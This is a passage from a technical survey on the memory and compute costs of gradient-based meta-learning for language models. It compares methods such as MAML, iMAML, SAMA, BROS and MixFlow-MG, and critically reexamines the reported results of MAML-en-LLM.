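Activations still take up memory, because computing the gradient for a correction in an early layer requires the activations of all the frozen layers above it. In *PERK*, Chen, Romanou and colleagues (2025) train a LoRA correction to store long documents, and they point out that memory still grows linearly with the number of inner steps if the software keeps each step's computation.

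*GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) is a more extreme case. Its inner loop changes only a few vectors placed before the text. For GPT-2 with 124 million weights, eight such vectors contain 6,144 numbers. Yet meta-training on texts of 1,024 tokens with standard software used about 60 GB of memory at its peak, while the model's weights take only half a gigabyte at 4 bytes each.

### Attention and second derivatives

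Activations grow with the length of the text in two ways. Each layer stores a fixed amount for each token, which grows linearly. Attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, also produces one number for each pair of tokens, which grows with the square of the length. For standard meta-gradient software, Kemaev and colleagues put the memory for activations at

$$O\big(BL(S + kS^2)\big),$$

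with $B$ texts per batch, $L$ layers, $S$ tokens per text and a constant $k$ that depends on the compiler. For a transformer with 489 million weights, the standard software would have needed 371 GB on a GPU even with checkpointed inner steps. Recomputing activations inside the network, block by block, brought this down to 180 GB.

The memory needed to store attention weights grows with the square of the text's length. A Llama model with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads that run in parallel. At 2 bytes per number, storing the attention weights from all heads in all layers takes about 2 GB for a text of 1,024 tokens and about 137 GB for one of 8,192 tokens.

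Ordinary training avoids storing these numbers by using fused attention kernels, which are GPU routines such as FlashAttention that compute attention in small blocks and never write out the whole table of pairs. A fused kernel needs a hand-written backward pass. A meta-gradient has to differentiate that backward pass, and the kernels in the standard libraries often have no code for this.

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, documents a switch for choosing between a flash kernel, a memory-efficient kernel and a plain "math" version. Users have run into trouble with both of the faster kernels:

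- In the forum thread *RuntimeError*, a user computing Hessian-vector products for a GPT model got an error stating that the derivative of the flash kernel's backward pass "is not implemented".
- In *2nd derivative for attn is not working*, another user met the same failure with the memory-efficient kernel in PyTorch 2.1.0, in code that had worked in version 1.13.0.

The workaround in both threads was to write attention out as plain matrix operations, which brings back the squared memory term. Forum posts are weak evidence about current versions, but Tandon and colleagues had the same problem in 2025 with the fused kernel in NVIDIA's cuDNN library. NVIDIA documents a backward pass for this kernel, but Tandon and colleagues report that it "does not support gradients of gradients". Their model trained 3.4 times slower than an ordinary transformer at 8,000 tokens, and they expect a custom kernel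 to recover much of the lost speed.

Some researchers have written their own attention code that supports second derivatives. Morehead's *jvp flash attention* provides a flash kernel with second-order derivatives, labelled as a beta release. Kuratov and colleagues wrote the second derivative of attention by hand, which cut their peak memory at 1,024 tokens from about 60 GB to 30 GB and the backward pass from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds. On short texts, plain attention was still the most practical choice. First-order MAML and Reptile don't need second derivatives because they never differentiate a backward pass.

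### One adapted copy per task

Each task in a MAML batch has its own adapted weights. The simplest way to save memory is to process the tasks one at a time, adding each task's meta-gradient to a running total and then discarding its adapted weights. Memory then holds only one set of adapted weights at a time, but running time grows with the number of tasks.

Handling tasks in parallel, or adapting to all of them before computing any outer gradient, requires a copy of the adapted weights for each task. Sinha and colleagues take the second approach with up to four tasks. They use one set of Adam moments for both loops to stabilise training, which also keeps the memory for the moments from growing with the number of tasks. For a model with 8 billion weights, four adapted copies would take 64 GB on top of the 16 GB for the starting weights. With 20 million LoRA weights, each copy takes 40 MB.

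Separate weights for each task also make batching harder. GPUs are efficient partly because they can run many texts through the same weights at once, but texts from different tasks each need their own model, as *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) points out. Its solution, (IA)³, leaves the weights unchanged and multiplies some activations by short learned vectors, one set per task, so texts from different tasks can share a batch. In-context learning doesn't have this problem, because everything specific to the task is in the prompt.

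### Tokens for in-context training

In-context meta-training has no inner states to save and needs only first derivatives, so it can use the fused kernels. The resources it needs depend mainly on the number of tokens. Sixteen film reviews of 60 tokens each, including labels, plus a 60-token query make a prompt of 1,020 tokens. MetaICL processes all 1,020 to score one answer, while multi-task training would process 60.

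The table compares the methods on this task for a model with 8 billion weights, using Adam in the inner loop. The token counts assume that each inner step covers all 16 examples.

| Training method | Tokens processed for one scored answer | Inner-loop memory, all weights adapted | Inner-loop memory, 20 million LoRA weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task training | 60 | none | none |
| In-context, last answer scored | 1,020 | none | none |
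| First-order MAML, five steps | 4,860 | 80 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Full MAML, five steps, checkpointed | 9,660, plus the Hessian-vector products | 400 GB | 1 GB |

These token counts are a worst case, since both families can train on more answers per prompt or adaptation. If the loss covers every answer in the prompt, as in the work of He and colleagues, the 1,020 tokens train the model on 17 answers, or 60 tokens each, the same as multi-task training. A gradient-based learner can adapt once and then score 16 queries, which cuts first-order MAML from 4,860 tokens per answer to 360. Sinha and colleagues combine long prompts with gradient-based adaptation. Their inner and outer loops both train on prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, and their training took more than twice as long as MetaICL's.

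A token also takes more computation in a long prompt than in a short text. Attention covers about 17 times as many pairs of tokens in one prompt of 1,020 tokens as in 17 separate texts of 60 tokens. This hardly matters at that length, because attention is a small part of the total work, but it matters more as prompts grow. *LazyFlash* (2026) speeds up fine-tuning only by skipping part of attention's backward pass. It made a full training step 1.20 times as fast at 8,000 tokens, 1.36 times at 16,000 and 1.66 times at 32,000, so the skipped work must have taken at least 17%, 26% and 40% of the step's time. Attention is therefore a large part of the work for He and colleagues' prompts of 32,000 tokens.

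### When an update is cheaper than a prompt

After meta-training, neither family needs meta-gradients. Updating the weights on the support examples takes compute only once, while putting the examples in the prompt adds compute to every query, so with enough queries the update must use less compute in total.

To find out how many, suppose a model with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token to make predictions and $6N$ per token to train, the estimates used in "Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning". Let the support examples contain $c$ tokens and each query $q$ tokens, and let the update take $T$ steps over all the examples. For $n$ queries, the costs are

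$$\text{prompt: } 2N(c+q)\,n, \qquad \text{update: } 6NTc + 2Nq\,n.$$

Updating the model takes less compute than keeping the examples in context when $n > 3T$, where $n$ is the number of queries and $T$ is the number of gradient steps. With five steps, that means more than 15 queries, regardless of model size or example length.

In the 2022 study, fine-tuning with the T-Few recipe takes about as much compute as answering 20 queries with the examples in the prompt. But the fine-tuned model had 11 billion weights, while the prompted model, GPT-3, had 175 billion. T-Few takes 1,000 steps on batches of eight, or roughly 195 passes over a typical set of 41 examples. If the same GPT-style model were used for both methods, fine-tuning would use less total compute only after about 615 queries.

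Caching makes a much larger difference. When a model processes a prompt, each layer computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which are used when later tokens attend to it. Software can store these vectors and reuse them for every query with the same examples. Only the query's $q$ tokens then need processing, but each must still attend to all $c$ cached tokens. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, explain that this reduces the cost of attention per query from proportional to the square of the full prompt length to $O(cq + q^2)$.

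In a model with $L$ layers and vectors of length $d$, attending to one cached token takes about $4d$ operations per layer, so the examples add $4Ldcq$ operations to each query. The update has an extra cost at the start. Building the cache takes one forward pass over the examples, while $T$ training steps cost as much as $3T$ forward passes. A forward pass costs $2Nc$ for the weights and, since each token attends only to earlier ones, about $2Ldc^2$ for attention. The update is therefore cheaper when

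$$n > \frac{(3T-1)(2Nc + 2Ldc^2)}{4Ldcq} = \frac{3T-1}{2q}\left(\frac{N}{Ld} + c\right).$$

For the 8-billion-weight Llama, with 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, $N/(Ld)$ is about 61,000. With 960 tokens of examples, queries of 60 tokens and five steps, the update takes less total computation than keeping the examples in context only after about 7,200 queries if the examples are cached, or 15 if they are not. For texts much longer than 61,000 tokens, the threshold grows in proportion to $c$. Kuratov and colleagues derive a similar rule, $n \gtrsim c(RT-1)/q$, by counting only attention. Their $R$ is the ratio of the computation in one update step to that in a forward pass, and the calculation above uses $R = 3$.

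The update compares better on real hardware than in these counts, because a GPU also spends time reading the cache from memory. Kuratov and colleagues timed their method on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. With 8,000 tokens of context, storing the text by gradient descent and answering once took 4.86 seconds, against 0.75 seconds for an ordinary prompt. They report that their method took less total time than the cached prompt after about 43 queries, or 61 with 16,000 tokens. Their individual timings give a higher figure. At 8,000 tokens, each later answer took 49 milliseconds from the cache and 23 from the compressed memory, so recovering the extra 4.1 seconds would take about 160 queries. That is still far below the formula's threshold of about 1,150 for a single gradient step and queries of 60 tokens.

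The cache also takes up memory. At 2 bytes per number, the keys and values of a model with this shape take about half a megabyte per token, or 0.5 GB for the sixteen reviews and 17 GB for a prompt of 32,000 tokens. Many recent models make the cache several times smaller by sharing keys and values between attention heads. A LoRA correction with 20 million weights takes 40 MB, however many examples it was trained on.

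Caching also works only if the examples stay the same from one query to the next. Upasani and colleagues got their best results by choosing examples similar to each query, which requires a new prompt every time. For prompts of up to 200 examples, Golchin and colleagues chose 20 for their similarity to the query and kept the rest fixed and cached. This matched or beat the best selection method they tested, at as little as a tenth of the cost. With weight updates, using different examples for each query would mean repeating the update each time.

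With very long contexts, a gradient update can take less time and memory than a prompt, even for a single query. Chen, Romanou and colleagues split a document into segments of 128 tokens and train on them as a batch, so attention never has to cover the whole text. On a GPU with 93 GB, a 64,000-token prompt took 32.6 seconds and 55.7 GB. Taking four gradient steps on the segments and then answering took 11.4 seconds and 19.6 GB. At 128,000 tokens, the prompt ran out of memory, while the update took 20.9 seconds. The prompt was more efficient for short texts. Because tokens in different segments can't attend to each other, the model can connect facts across segments only through its updated weights.

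## Ways to make meta-gradients cheaper

For a model with 8 billion weights, five inner steps with Adam require 400 GB of saved states, and the second derivatives need additional memory. First-order MAML and Reptile ignore the second derivatives. Other methods keep some or all of the second-derivative information and save memory in other ways, though this usually makes the meta-gradient less accurate.

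### Differentiating only the last inner steps

Truncated unrolling runs all $k$ inner steps but differentiates through only the last $m$ of them:

$$\big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_S(\theta_{k-m})\big)\cdots\big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_S(\theta_{k-1})\big)\,\nabla L_Q(\theta_k).$$

This is first-order MAML when $m = 0$ and full MAML when $m = k$. The software has to save states only for the last $m$ steps, so differentiating through two of the five steps in the example would take 160 GB instead of 400 GB. Chen, Romanou and colleagues combine truncation with LoRA to train models that store documents in their weights.

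The missing factors bias the meta-gradient, and averaging over more tasks doesn't remove the bias. In the earlier example with one weight and two tasks, full MAML with two inner steps settles at 0.985, first-order MAML at 0.80, and truncation to the last step at 0.94. Each inner step multiplies the influence of the starting weight on task 2 by 0.2, so two steps should multiply it by 0.04. Truncation applies the factor only once, so task 2 has five times too much influence on the meta-gradient.

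Zhang, Jaeger Mountain and colleagues (2026), in *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation*, calculate how large the error can get. If the curvature of the support loss never exceeds $H$ in size, the error of the truncated meta-gradient is at most

$$\big[(1+\alpha H)^k - (1+\alpha H)^m\big]\,\lVert \nabla L_Q(\theta_k)\rVert.$$

With five steps and $\alpha H = 0.25$, the bracketed factor in the worst-case error bound is 2.05 for first-order MAML, 1.80 for truncation that keeps the last step, and 1.49 for truncation that keeps the last two. Truncation therefore reduces the worst-case error only slightly compared with first-order MAML unless it keeps most of the steps. The worst case is a loss that curves downward in every direction, so typical errors should be smaller.

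Their own method, BinomMAML, multiplies out the product of factors and keeps only the terms with few Hessians. The simplest version is

$$\nabla L_Q(\theta_k) - \alpha \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \nabla^2 L_S(\theta_i)\,\nabla L_Q(\theta_k).$$

This approximation uses the Hessian of every step. The Hessian-vector products don't depend on one another, so a GPU can compute them in parallel if it has room for all of them at once. In the five-step example, one round of products lowers the bracket to 0.80. The approximation works only if the step size times the curvature is small. In the one-weight example, that value is 0.8 for task 2, which is too large. With two inner steps, the approximation gives task 2 a factor of −0.6 instead of 0.04, and the starting weight settles at 1.33, further from the correct 0.985 than first-order MAML's 0.80.

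### Using only the end of the inner loop

Implicit differentiation needs none of the intermediate steps. In iMAML, Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, change the inner loop so that it minimises the support loss plus a penalty for moving away from the starting weights:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; L_S(\phi) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \phi - \theta\rVert^2.$$

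At the minimum, the gradient is zero, so $\nabla L_S(\theta^*) + \lambda(\theta^* - \theta) = 0$. This must remain true when the starting weights $\theta$ change a little. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\theta} = \Big(I + \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla^2 L_S(\theta^*)\Big)^{-1}.$$

The meta-gradient is this matrix times the query gradient at $\theta^*$. The formula doesn't include the path to $\theta^*$, so the software doesn't have to store it, and the inner loop can take any number of steps with any optimiser. The penalty makes the adapted weights depend on the starting weights. Without it, a long inner loop would reach nearly the same solution from any nearby starting point, and the outer loop would have almost nothing to improve.

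Inverting a matrix with billions of rows is infeasible, so iMAML approximates the answer with conjugate gradient, an iterative method that computes one Hessian-vector product per round. iMAML therefore still needs second derivatives, but only at one point.

The formula is correct only if the inner loop has reached its minimum, and a few gradient steps usually don't reach it. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the inner loop takes one step of size 0.2 on the two one-weight tasks. Task 2 happens to reach its minimum in that step, but task 1 doesn't. Moving the starting weight by 0.1 moves task 1's adapted weight by 0.08, but the formula gives 0.05. The meta-gradient therefore gives task 1 too little influence, and the starting weight settles at 0.71 instead of 0.80. After five steps, the formula's error for task 1 falls to about 7%. iMAML is better suited to tasks with enough support examples for a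 long inner loop than to a task with eight film reviews.

Zhang, Jaeger Mountain and colleagues compared these methods on few-shot image classification, with five classes per task and test classes left out of meta-training. TieredImageNet is a larger collection of photographs than MiniImagenet. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | MiniImagenet, 1 image per class | MiniImagenet, 5 images | TieredImageNet, 1 image | TieredImageNet, 5 images |
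|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAML, five inner steps | 46.5 | 64.2 | 47.0 | 65.1 |
| First-order MAML | 44.6 | 63.0 | 43.5 | 63.3 |
| Reptile | 42.1 | 61.1 | 45.1 | 61.3 |
| Truncated to the last step | 44.5 | 62.4 | 43.7 | 64.2 |
| Truncated to the last four steps | 44.8 | 63.4 | 44.9 | 64.8 |
| BinomMAML, one round | 45.5 | 62.4 | 46.2 | 64.5 |
| iMAML, four solver rounds | 45.4 | 62.6 | 45.4 | 61.8 |

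The approximations reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 4.4 points. The reported uncertainty is about 0.9 points with one image per class and 0.5 with five, so many of the differences between the approximations may be noise. The researchers also stopped training early, after 20,000 iterations, to make the effect of meta-gradient errors easier to see. MAML had time to converge, but methods with less accurate gradients learn more slowly and might have caught up later.

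### Replacing second derivatives with differences

Choe, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Making Scalable Meta Learning Practical*, simplify implicit differentiation until it needs only ordinary backward passes. Their method, SAMA, is designed for outer loops that train something other than the starting weights, such as a set of numbers $\eta$ that determine how much each training example counts. It makes three changes:

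- It replaces the matrix that iMAML has to invert with the identity, so there is no system of equations to solve.
- It multiplies the query gradient by a diagonal matrix that accounts for how Adam rescales each weight's step. Most earlier implicit methods assumed plain gradient descent, which made their meta-gradients wrong for models that train with Adam.
- It estimates the remaining second derivative by comparing two gradients.

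If $v$ is the rescaled query gradient, $L$ the training loss and $\epsilon$ a small number, the result is

$$-\frac{\nabla_\eta L(\theta^* + \epsilon v,\, \eta) - \nabla_\eta L(\theta^* - \epsilon v,\, \eta)}{2\epsilon}.$$

This takes three backward passes, one for the query gradient and two for the difference. All three are first-order, so the fused attention kernels and the standard tools for training on several GPUs work as usual. On one GPU, SAMA was up to 1.7 times as fast as other meta-gradient methods and used as little as half the memory. On several GPUs, it was up to 4.8 times as fast and used as little as a quarter of the memory. Using SAMA to learn weights for the training data also improved text classification with BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller than current language models.

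The identity matrix is a crude approximation, although Choe and colleagues found that it gave accurate meta-gradients on a regression problem with a known exact answer. They also acknowledge that a few inner-loop steps are unlikely to meet the condition that the implicit formula requires.

SAMA offers no advantage for training starting weights. If we replace the matrix in iMAML's formula with the identity, the meta-gradient is the query gradient at the adapted weights, as in first-order MAML. Choe and colleagues chose to work on training data partly because large models can already learn from a few examples without meta-training.

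### Random directions and subspaces

Software can differentiate a calculation in two ways. Reverse mode is the ordinary backward pass, from the loss back to the weights. One pass gives the derivative for every weight, but the software has to store the activations until the pass reaches them. Forward mode starts at the weights and computes, alongside each intermediate result, how fast that result would change if the weights moved in a given direction. The software can discard activations as it goes, but each pass covers only one direction.

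Forward-mode differentiation can carry derivatives through the entire inner loop without storing its intermediate states, but the meta-gradient needs one pass for every number the outer loop trains. This is practical for a few step sizes. Learning the starting weights of a model with 8 billion parameters would take 8 billion passes.

Using random directions to estimate the meta-gradient $g$ takes less computation. Let $u$ be a vector of random signs ($\pm 1$), one for each of the $d$ starting weights. One forward-mode pass gives the slope of the query loss along $u$, and the slope times $u$ is an unbiased estimate of $g$. But its expected squared error is $(d-1)\lVert g\rVert^2$, so for a model with many weights a single estimate is almost all noise.

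*BROS* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses randomness more sparingly. It is also an implicit method, but it doesn't wait for the inner loop to converge. At each iteration, it takes one step on the model's weights, one on an estimate of the solution to the implicit linear system, and one on whatever the outer loop trains. To save memory, it takes the first two steps in a random subspace. For a weight matrix with $m$ rows, it draws a random matrix $P$ with $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and changes the weights only by adding $PB$, where $B$ is smaller than the original matrix. In most experiments, $r$ was a quarter of full size.

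A Hessian-vector product computed in the subspace and mapped back to full size is biased. BROS corrects the bias with one extra product along random sign vectors, so the estimate is right on average. Its variance still grows as the subspace shrinks. In the paper's worst-case analysis, the number of iterations needed grows with the eighth power of $m/r$, so a quarter-size subspace needs about 65,000 times as many.

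The experiments showed no penalty of that size. In one, a GPT-style model with 280 million weights learned how to mix text from 17 sources. A second model of the same size, trained on that mixture, had an average loss of 2.811, compared with 2.810 for the same approach without subspaces, and BROS used about 45% less peak memory. However, the outer loop only had to learn how much to use each source, which is a much smaller problem than learning a starting point for every weight. The guarantees also assume that the inner loss curves upward in every direction and so has a single minimum, which isn't true of neural networks.

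### Computing the same gradient in a cheaper order

MixFlow-MG, introduced by Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, computes the exact meta-gradient and saves memory by using forward-mode differentiation for one part of the calculation.

That part is the Hessian-vector product at each inner step, which measures how the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction $v$. Consider a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the loss $a^2 b$. Its gradient is $(2ab,\, a^2)$. At $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, with $v = (1, 3)$, there are two ways to compute the product:

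- **Reverse over reverse**, the standard method, takes the dot product of the gradient with $v$, which is $2ab + 3a^2$, and differentiates it with a second backward pass. The result is $(2b + 6a,\, 2a) = (10, 2)$.
- **Forward over reverse** moves the weights to $(1 + \epsilon,\, 2 + 3\epsilon)$ and tracks the gradient as it changes. To first order in $\epsilon$, the gradient becomes $(4 + 10\epsilon,\, 1 + 2\epsilon)$, so its rate of change is $(10, 2)$.

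Reverse over reverse and forward over reverse give the same result, but reverse over reverse needs much more memory for a large network. It differentiates through the first backward pass, so it also has to store that pass's intermediate results. Forward over reverse computes the derivatives alongside the first backward pass and doesn't need to store the pass's intermediate results.

Standard software uses the less efficient method because its outer backward pass multiplies each matrix by a vector on the left, giving $v^\top H$ for the Hessian $H$. Forward mode multiplies by a vector on the right, giving $Hv$. These products differ for most matrices, but a Hessian is symmetric whenever the loss has continuous second derivatives, so the two contain the same numbers. However, the software never writes out the Hessian, and the compilers in the benchmarks did not switch to forward mode automatically.

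To use the shortcut, the programmer makes the inner gradient a separate input to the inner update and attaches a custom differentiation rule to that gradient. When the outer backward pass reaches the gradient, the rule computes the product using forward-over-reverse differentiation. The change takes a few lines of code in JAX or PyTorch. All the public code for gradient-based meta-learning that Kemaev and colleagues checked used reverse-over-reverse.

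The savings are largest for deep networks. Both methods can recompute activations one transformer block at a time, but reverse over reverse still needs a saved checkpoint for every block. With forward over reverse, one buffer serves all the blocks. Its memory for activations therefore grows as

$$O\big(B(S + \hat{k}S^2)\big),$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $S$ is the text length and $\hat{k}$ is a much smaller constant than in the standard method. The number of layers no longer matters. The term that grows with the square of the text length remains.

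On GPUs, the method also needs to save each inner step's gradient instead of recomputing it. For the transformer with 489 million weights from the previous section, forward over reverse alone reduced memory only from 180 GB to 175 GB, but saving the gradients as well reduced it to 55 GB. Saving the gradients didn't help the standard method, which then needed 182 GB. On TPUs, Google's AI chips, forward over reverse alone reduced memory from 124 GB to 44 GB.

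### What the MixFlow-MG benchmark measured

Kemaev and colleagues tested three kinds of outer loop. The first trained the starting weights, as in MAML, the second trained a separate learning rate for each weight, and the third trained a second network that sets how much each training example counts. They ran 135 configurations of each, with models of 57 to 306 million weights, texts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and two to eight inner steps.

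The main measure in the MixFlow-MG experiments was dynamic memory, which covers the activations and other temporary results that the software reuses at each inner step. MixFlow-MG cut dynamic memory by about 75% for 80% of the configurations, and the largest reductions exceeded 90%. It was up to 25% faster on GPUs and 20% faster on TPUs, with a median speedup of 12% on both.

These times are relative to a baseline that also recomputes activations block by block, which saves memory but takes extra time. In a separate test on a TPU, MixFlow-MG took 0.94 seconds per step on the smallest model, which has 44 million weights, and the baseline took 1.05. The standard method without block-by-block recomputation took 0.75 seconds but used 70 GB of memory against 13 GB. The standard method can therefore be faster when a model fits easily in memory.

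The largest memory reductions were in a series of models with up to 16 billion weights, each with two inner steps. Dynamic memory fell by a factor of about 10 on GPUs and 23 to 25 on TPUs. From 1 billion weights up, the standard version needed more than ten times the available memory, so it can't have run. Its memory figures presumably come from the compiler's plan for the calculation, and Kemaev and colleagues caution that compilers may behave unpredictably so far beyond their usual range.

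MixFlow-MG reduces only dynamic memory. The saved weights and optimiser states take as much memory as before, and they make up most of the total once the activations shrink. Total memory on the same series of models fell by a factor of 4 to 6. In the example with 8 billion weights, the 400 GB of saved states would remain. Kemaev and colleagues suggest spreading these states across several chips, recovering Adam's earlier states by running its updates backward, or saving fewer states and recomputing the rest. LoRA would reduce the states to about 1 GB, so most of MixFlow-MG's saving should carry over to the total, but the benchmark didn't include LoRA.

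The benchmark measured memory and speed but not how well any model learned. MixFlow-MG computes the exact meta-gradient, so a model should learn just as it would with the standard method, and any instability in training should remain.

Forward mode also limits which attention code can be used. *BEM* (2026), which uses forward-mode products to remove concepts from an image-generating model, switches to PyTorch's plain attention because, according to a comment in its code, "fused kernels have no forward mode". A PyTorch version of MixFlow-MG would have the same problem. The hand-written attention code of Kuratov and colleagues avoids it. For longer texts, their fastest version used PyTorch's fused kernel for the forward pass only, while a version written entirely by hand used by far the least memory.

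### Meta-gradients in training runs

Much of the recent work that uses meta-gradients in training learns which data to train on. This is easier than learning starting weights because it can avoid the Hessian. Suppose the inner step weights the loss $\ell_i$ of example $i$ by $w_i$, so that $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$. The effect of $w_i$ on the query loss is then

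$$\frac{\partial L_Q(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\alpha\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_Q(\theta').$$

The right-hand side has only first derivatives. If training on an example moves the model's parameters in a direction that lowers the query loss, the outer loop raises the weight on that example.

Several papers from 2026 use versions of this idea:

- *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) trains a model on people's preferences between answers, some of which have the wrong label. It estimates the dot product by moving the LoRA weights slightly forward and backward along the query gradient and comparing each example's loss at the two points.
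- *MetaOPD* (2026) learns a weight for each token when a smaller student model learns from a teacher. Its one-step meta-gradient also accounts for the optimiser's state and for gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update.
- *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) trains a model to write training data that will give another model a chosen property. It accounts for several training steps, including the effect of Adam, so it can't rely on the one-step formula.

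Meta-gradients for starting weights are harder to compute efficiently, and researchers have handled them in different ways. *Nexus* (2026) changes how a language model pretrains so that gradients from different tasks point in more similar directions, an approach close to Reptile. It uses first-order steps because, according to the paper, exact Hessian products are prohibitive in practical pretraining, where they work poorly with fused attention kernels and need extra memory across many machines.

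The largest exact example here is *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, which trains a model with 3 billion weights by differentiating through its inner loop. The model takes one inner step per 1,000 tokens, or about 128 steps for a text of 128,000 tokens. The inner loop changes only part of the last quarter of the network's layers, which keeps the saved states small. At 128,000 tokens, training was 1.2 times as fast as for an ordinary transformer, because the model attends only to a sliding window of recent text. At 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the training, it was much slower than for an ordinary transformer. The paper proposes starting from an ordinary pretrained transformer, so that only a small part of the training needs meta-gradients, but does not test this.

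## MAML-style training of language models

Researchers used gradient-based meta-learning on language models before they used in-context meta-training. In 2019, Dou, Yu and Anastasopoulos applied MAML and its variants to BERT, which was normally fine-tuned separately for each task. On GLUE, a set of English language-understanding benchmarks, their models beat several strong baselines when data was scarce. BERT's final classification layer had one output per label, so starting weights learned on two-label tasks didn't fit a task with five. In 2020, Bansal, Jha and McCallum addressed this with LEOPARD, which generated part of that layer from the support examples. In tests on 17 tasks, with as few as four examples per label, its starting weights performed better than those from multi-task training.

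GPT-style models avoid that obstacle because they answer in text, so every task shares the same output layer. Their size is the harder problem. None of the three methods below clearly computes the exact meta-gradient, and two of them train only LoRA weights in most or all of their experiments.

### Adding an inner step to MetaICL

MAML-en-LLM, the method of Sinha and colleagues, keeps MetaICL's prompts and data splits and adds an inner step before each update. One round goes as follows:

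1. Draw a training prompt that contains solved examples and a last one to answer.
2. Copy the model and take one gradient step on the copy to lower its loss on that prompt.
3. Draw a second prompt and measure the adapted copy's loss on it.
4. Use that loss to update the original weights.

A second version makes four copies of the model, adapts each to a different prompt and averages the results before it updates the original weights. The base model is GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million weights.

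Here, unusually, a "task" is a randomly drawn batch of one prompt. The method's description doesn't require the prompts for the inner step and the outer loss to come from the same dataset. If the inner step uses a film-review prompt and the outer loss uses a trivia prompt, the training rewards steps on one dataset that also help on another. That may reduce interference between tasks, but it's different from learning to learn a task quickly from its own examples.

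The main test also has no inner loop. The model sees up to 16 labelled examples in its prompt, cut to 256 tokens, and answers with its weights unchanged. The results therefore show whether training with an inner step improves in-context learning.

### Where the second derivative went

Sinha and colleagues present the outer update as second-order, and their formula contains a second derivative because it differentiates the adapted copy's loss with respect to the original weights. Their printed algorithm has no such term. It passes the query loss at the adapted weights directly to the Adam update for the original weights, omitting the gradient sign, presumably by mistake. The text describes gradients "with respect to the adapted parameters", and applying those to the original weights is first-order MAML.

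The paper's memory estimate also suggests that the experiments may well have used first-order MAML, although only the training code could settle this. In the estimate, MetaICL stores two numbers per model weight, the weight itself and its gradient, while MAML-en-LLM stores $k+2$ numbers per weight for $k$ tasks. At 4 bytes per number, that comes to 2.8 GB for MetaICL and 8.5 GB for MAML-en-LLM with four tasks. The estimate leaves out the inner step's activations, which an exact meta-gradient would also need.

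Training for 50,000 steps on eight GPUs took about 12 hours, compared with about 5 for MetaICL.

### One set of moments for two loops

The inner loop's optimiser matters more than one might expect when it takes only one step. Just after a reset, Adam's two running averages reflect only one gradient $g$, so each weight's step is

$$\alpha\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2}} = \pm\alpha.$$

Sinha and colleagues found that resetting the inner optimiser after each outer update gave the inner steps too much influence, especially late in training, when gradients are small. This happens because the first step after a reset moves every weight by the full step size, however small its gradient. They therefore used the same running averages in both loops.

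They tested this on NLI after training on other kinds of task, with a tenth of the data and two random seeds. The one-task version scored 42.0 and 42.8 with shared averages, 40.0 and 38.6 with separate averages, and 36.4 and 35.6 with plain gradient descent in both loops. MetaICL scored 34.8 and 36.0. Sharing the averages helped in both runs, and an adaptive optimiser in the outer loop helped at least as much.

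Sharing Adam's running average between the two loops also changes what the outer loop optimises. In the printed algorithm, the support gradient enters the average first and the query gradient second, and the outer step then follows the average. With Adam's usual settings, nearly half of the average comes from support gradients computed at the original weights, which are the gradients MetaICL uses. The outer step is therefore roughly a blend of a MetaICL update and a first-order MAML update. Two-step Reptile combines the same two gradients. Because the step size is only $10^{-5}$ in both loops, the two gradients are probably similar, so we shouldn't expect the trained models to differ much from MetaICL's.

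### How the results depend on the count

Sinha and colleagues report that their method beat MetaICL on unseen domains in five of seven splits for direct models and four of seven for channel models, which predict the input from the label. The table gives the scores, with the number of unseen-domain test datasets in parentheses.

| Trained on → tested on | Direct MetaICL | Direct, one task | Direct, four tasks | Channel MetaICL | Channel, one task | Channel, four tasks |
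|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets → small datasets (4) | 42.5 | 34.6 | 43.2 | 48.7 | 51.2 | 50.9 |
| Classification → classification (4) | 38.1 | 42.9 | 40.7 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 49.0 |
| Non-classification → classification (4) | 36.1 | 31.6 | 32.5 | 44.1 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| QA → QA (4) | 59.9 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| Non-QA → QA (4) | 38.3 | 34.9 | 40.5 | 48.5 | 46.8 | 47.1 |
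| Non-NLI → NLI (1) | 78.9 | 80.6 | 60.5 | 55.7 | 64.6 | 65.0 |
| Non-paraphrase → paraphrase (1) | 59.9 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 48.5 | 59.2 | 58.0 |

The count of five uses the better of the two direct versions in each row. Each version alone beats MetaICL in three rows. A method with two attempts at each split will win more often than one with a single attempt, even if they are equally good. Averaged over the seven splits, direct MetaICL scores 50.5, the one-task version 45.7 and the four-task version 44.4.

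Both new channel versions score higher than channel MetaICL in the same four rows, and they lead it by about three points on average. Almost all of that lead comes from the last two rows, which have one dataset each. In the other five splits, channel MetaICL averages 49.6 and the new versions average 49.8 and 49.9. The paraphrase row may also contain an error. Its channel MetaICL scores, an average of 48.49 and a worst case of 46.87, are identical to those in the row for question answering after other training. Two unrelated test sets are unlikely to match to the second decimal place in both columns.

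Sinha and colleagues call an improvement significant when it appears in both the average and the worst case over five draws of prompt examples. This criterion isn't a statistical test, and it doesn't account for variation between training runs because they trained with a single seed.

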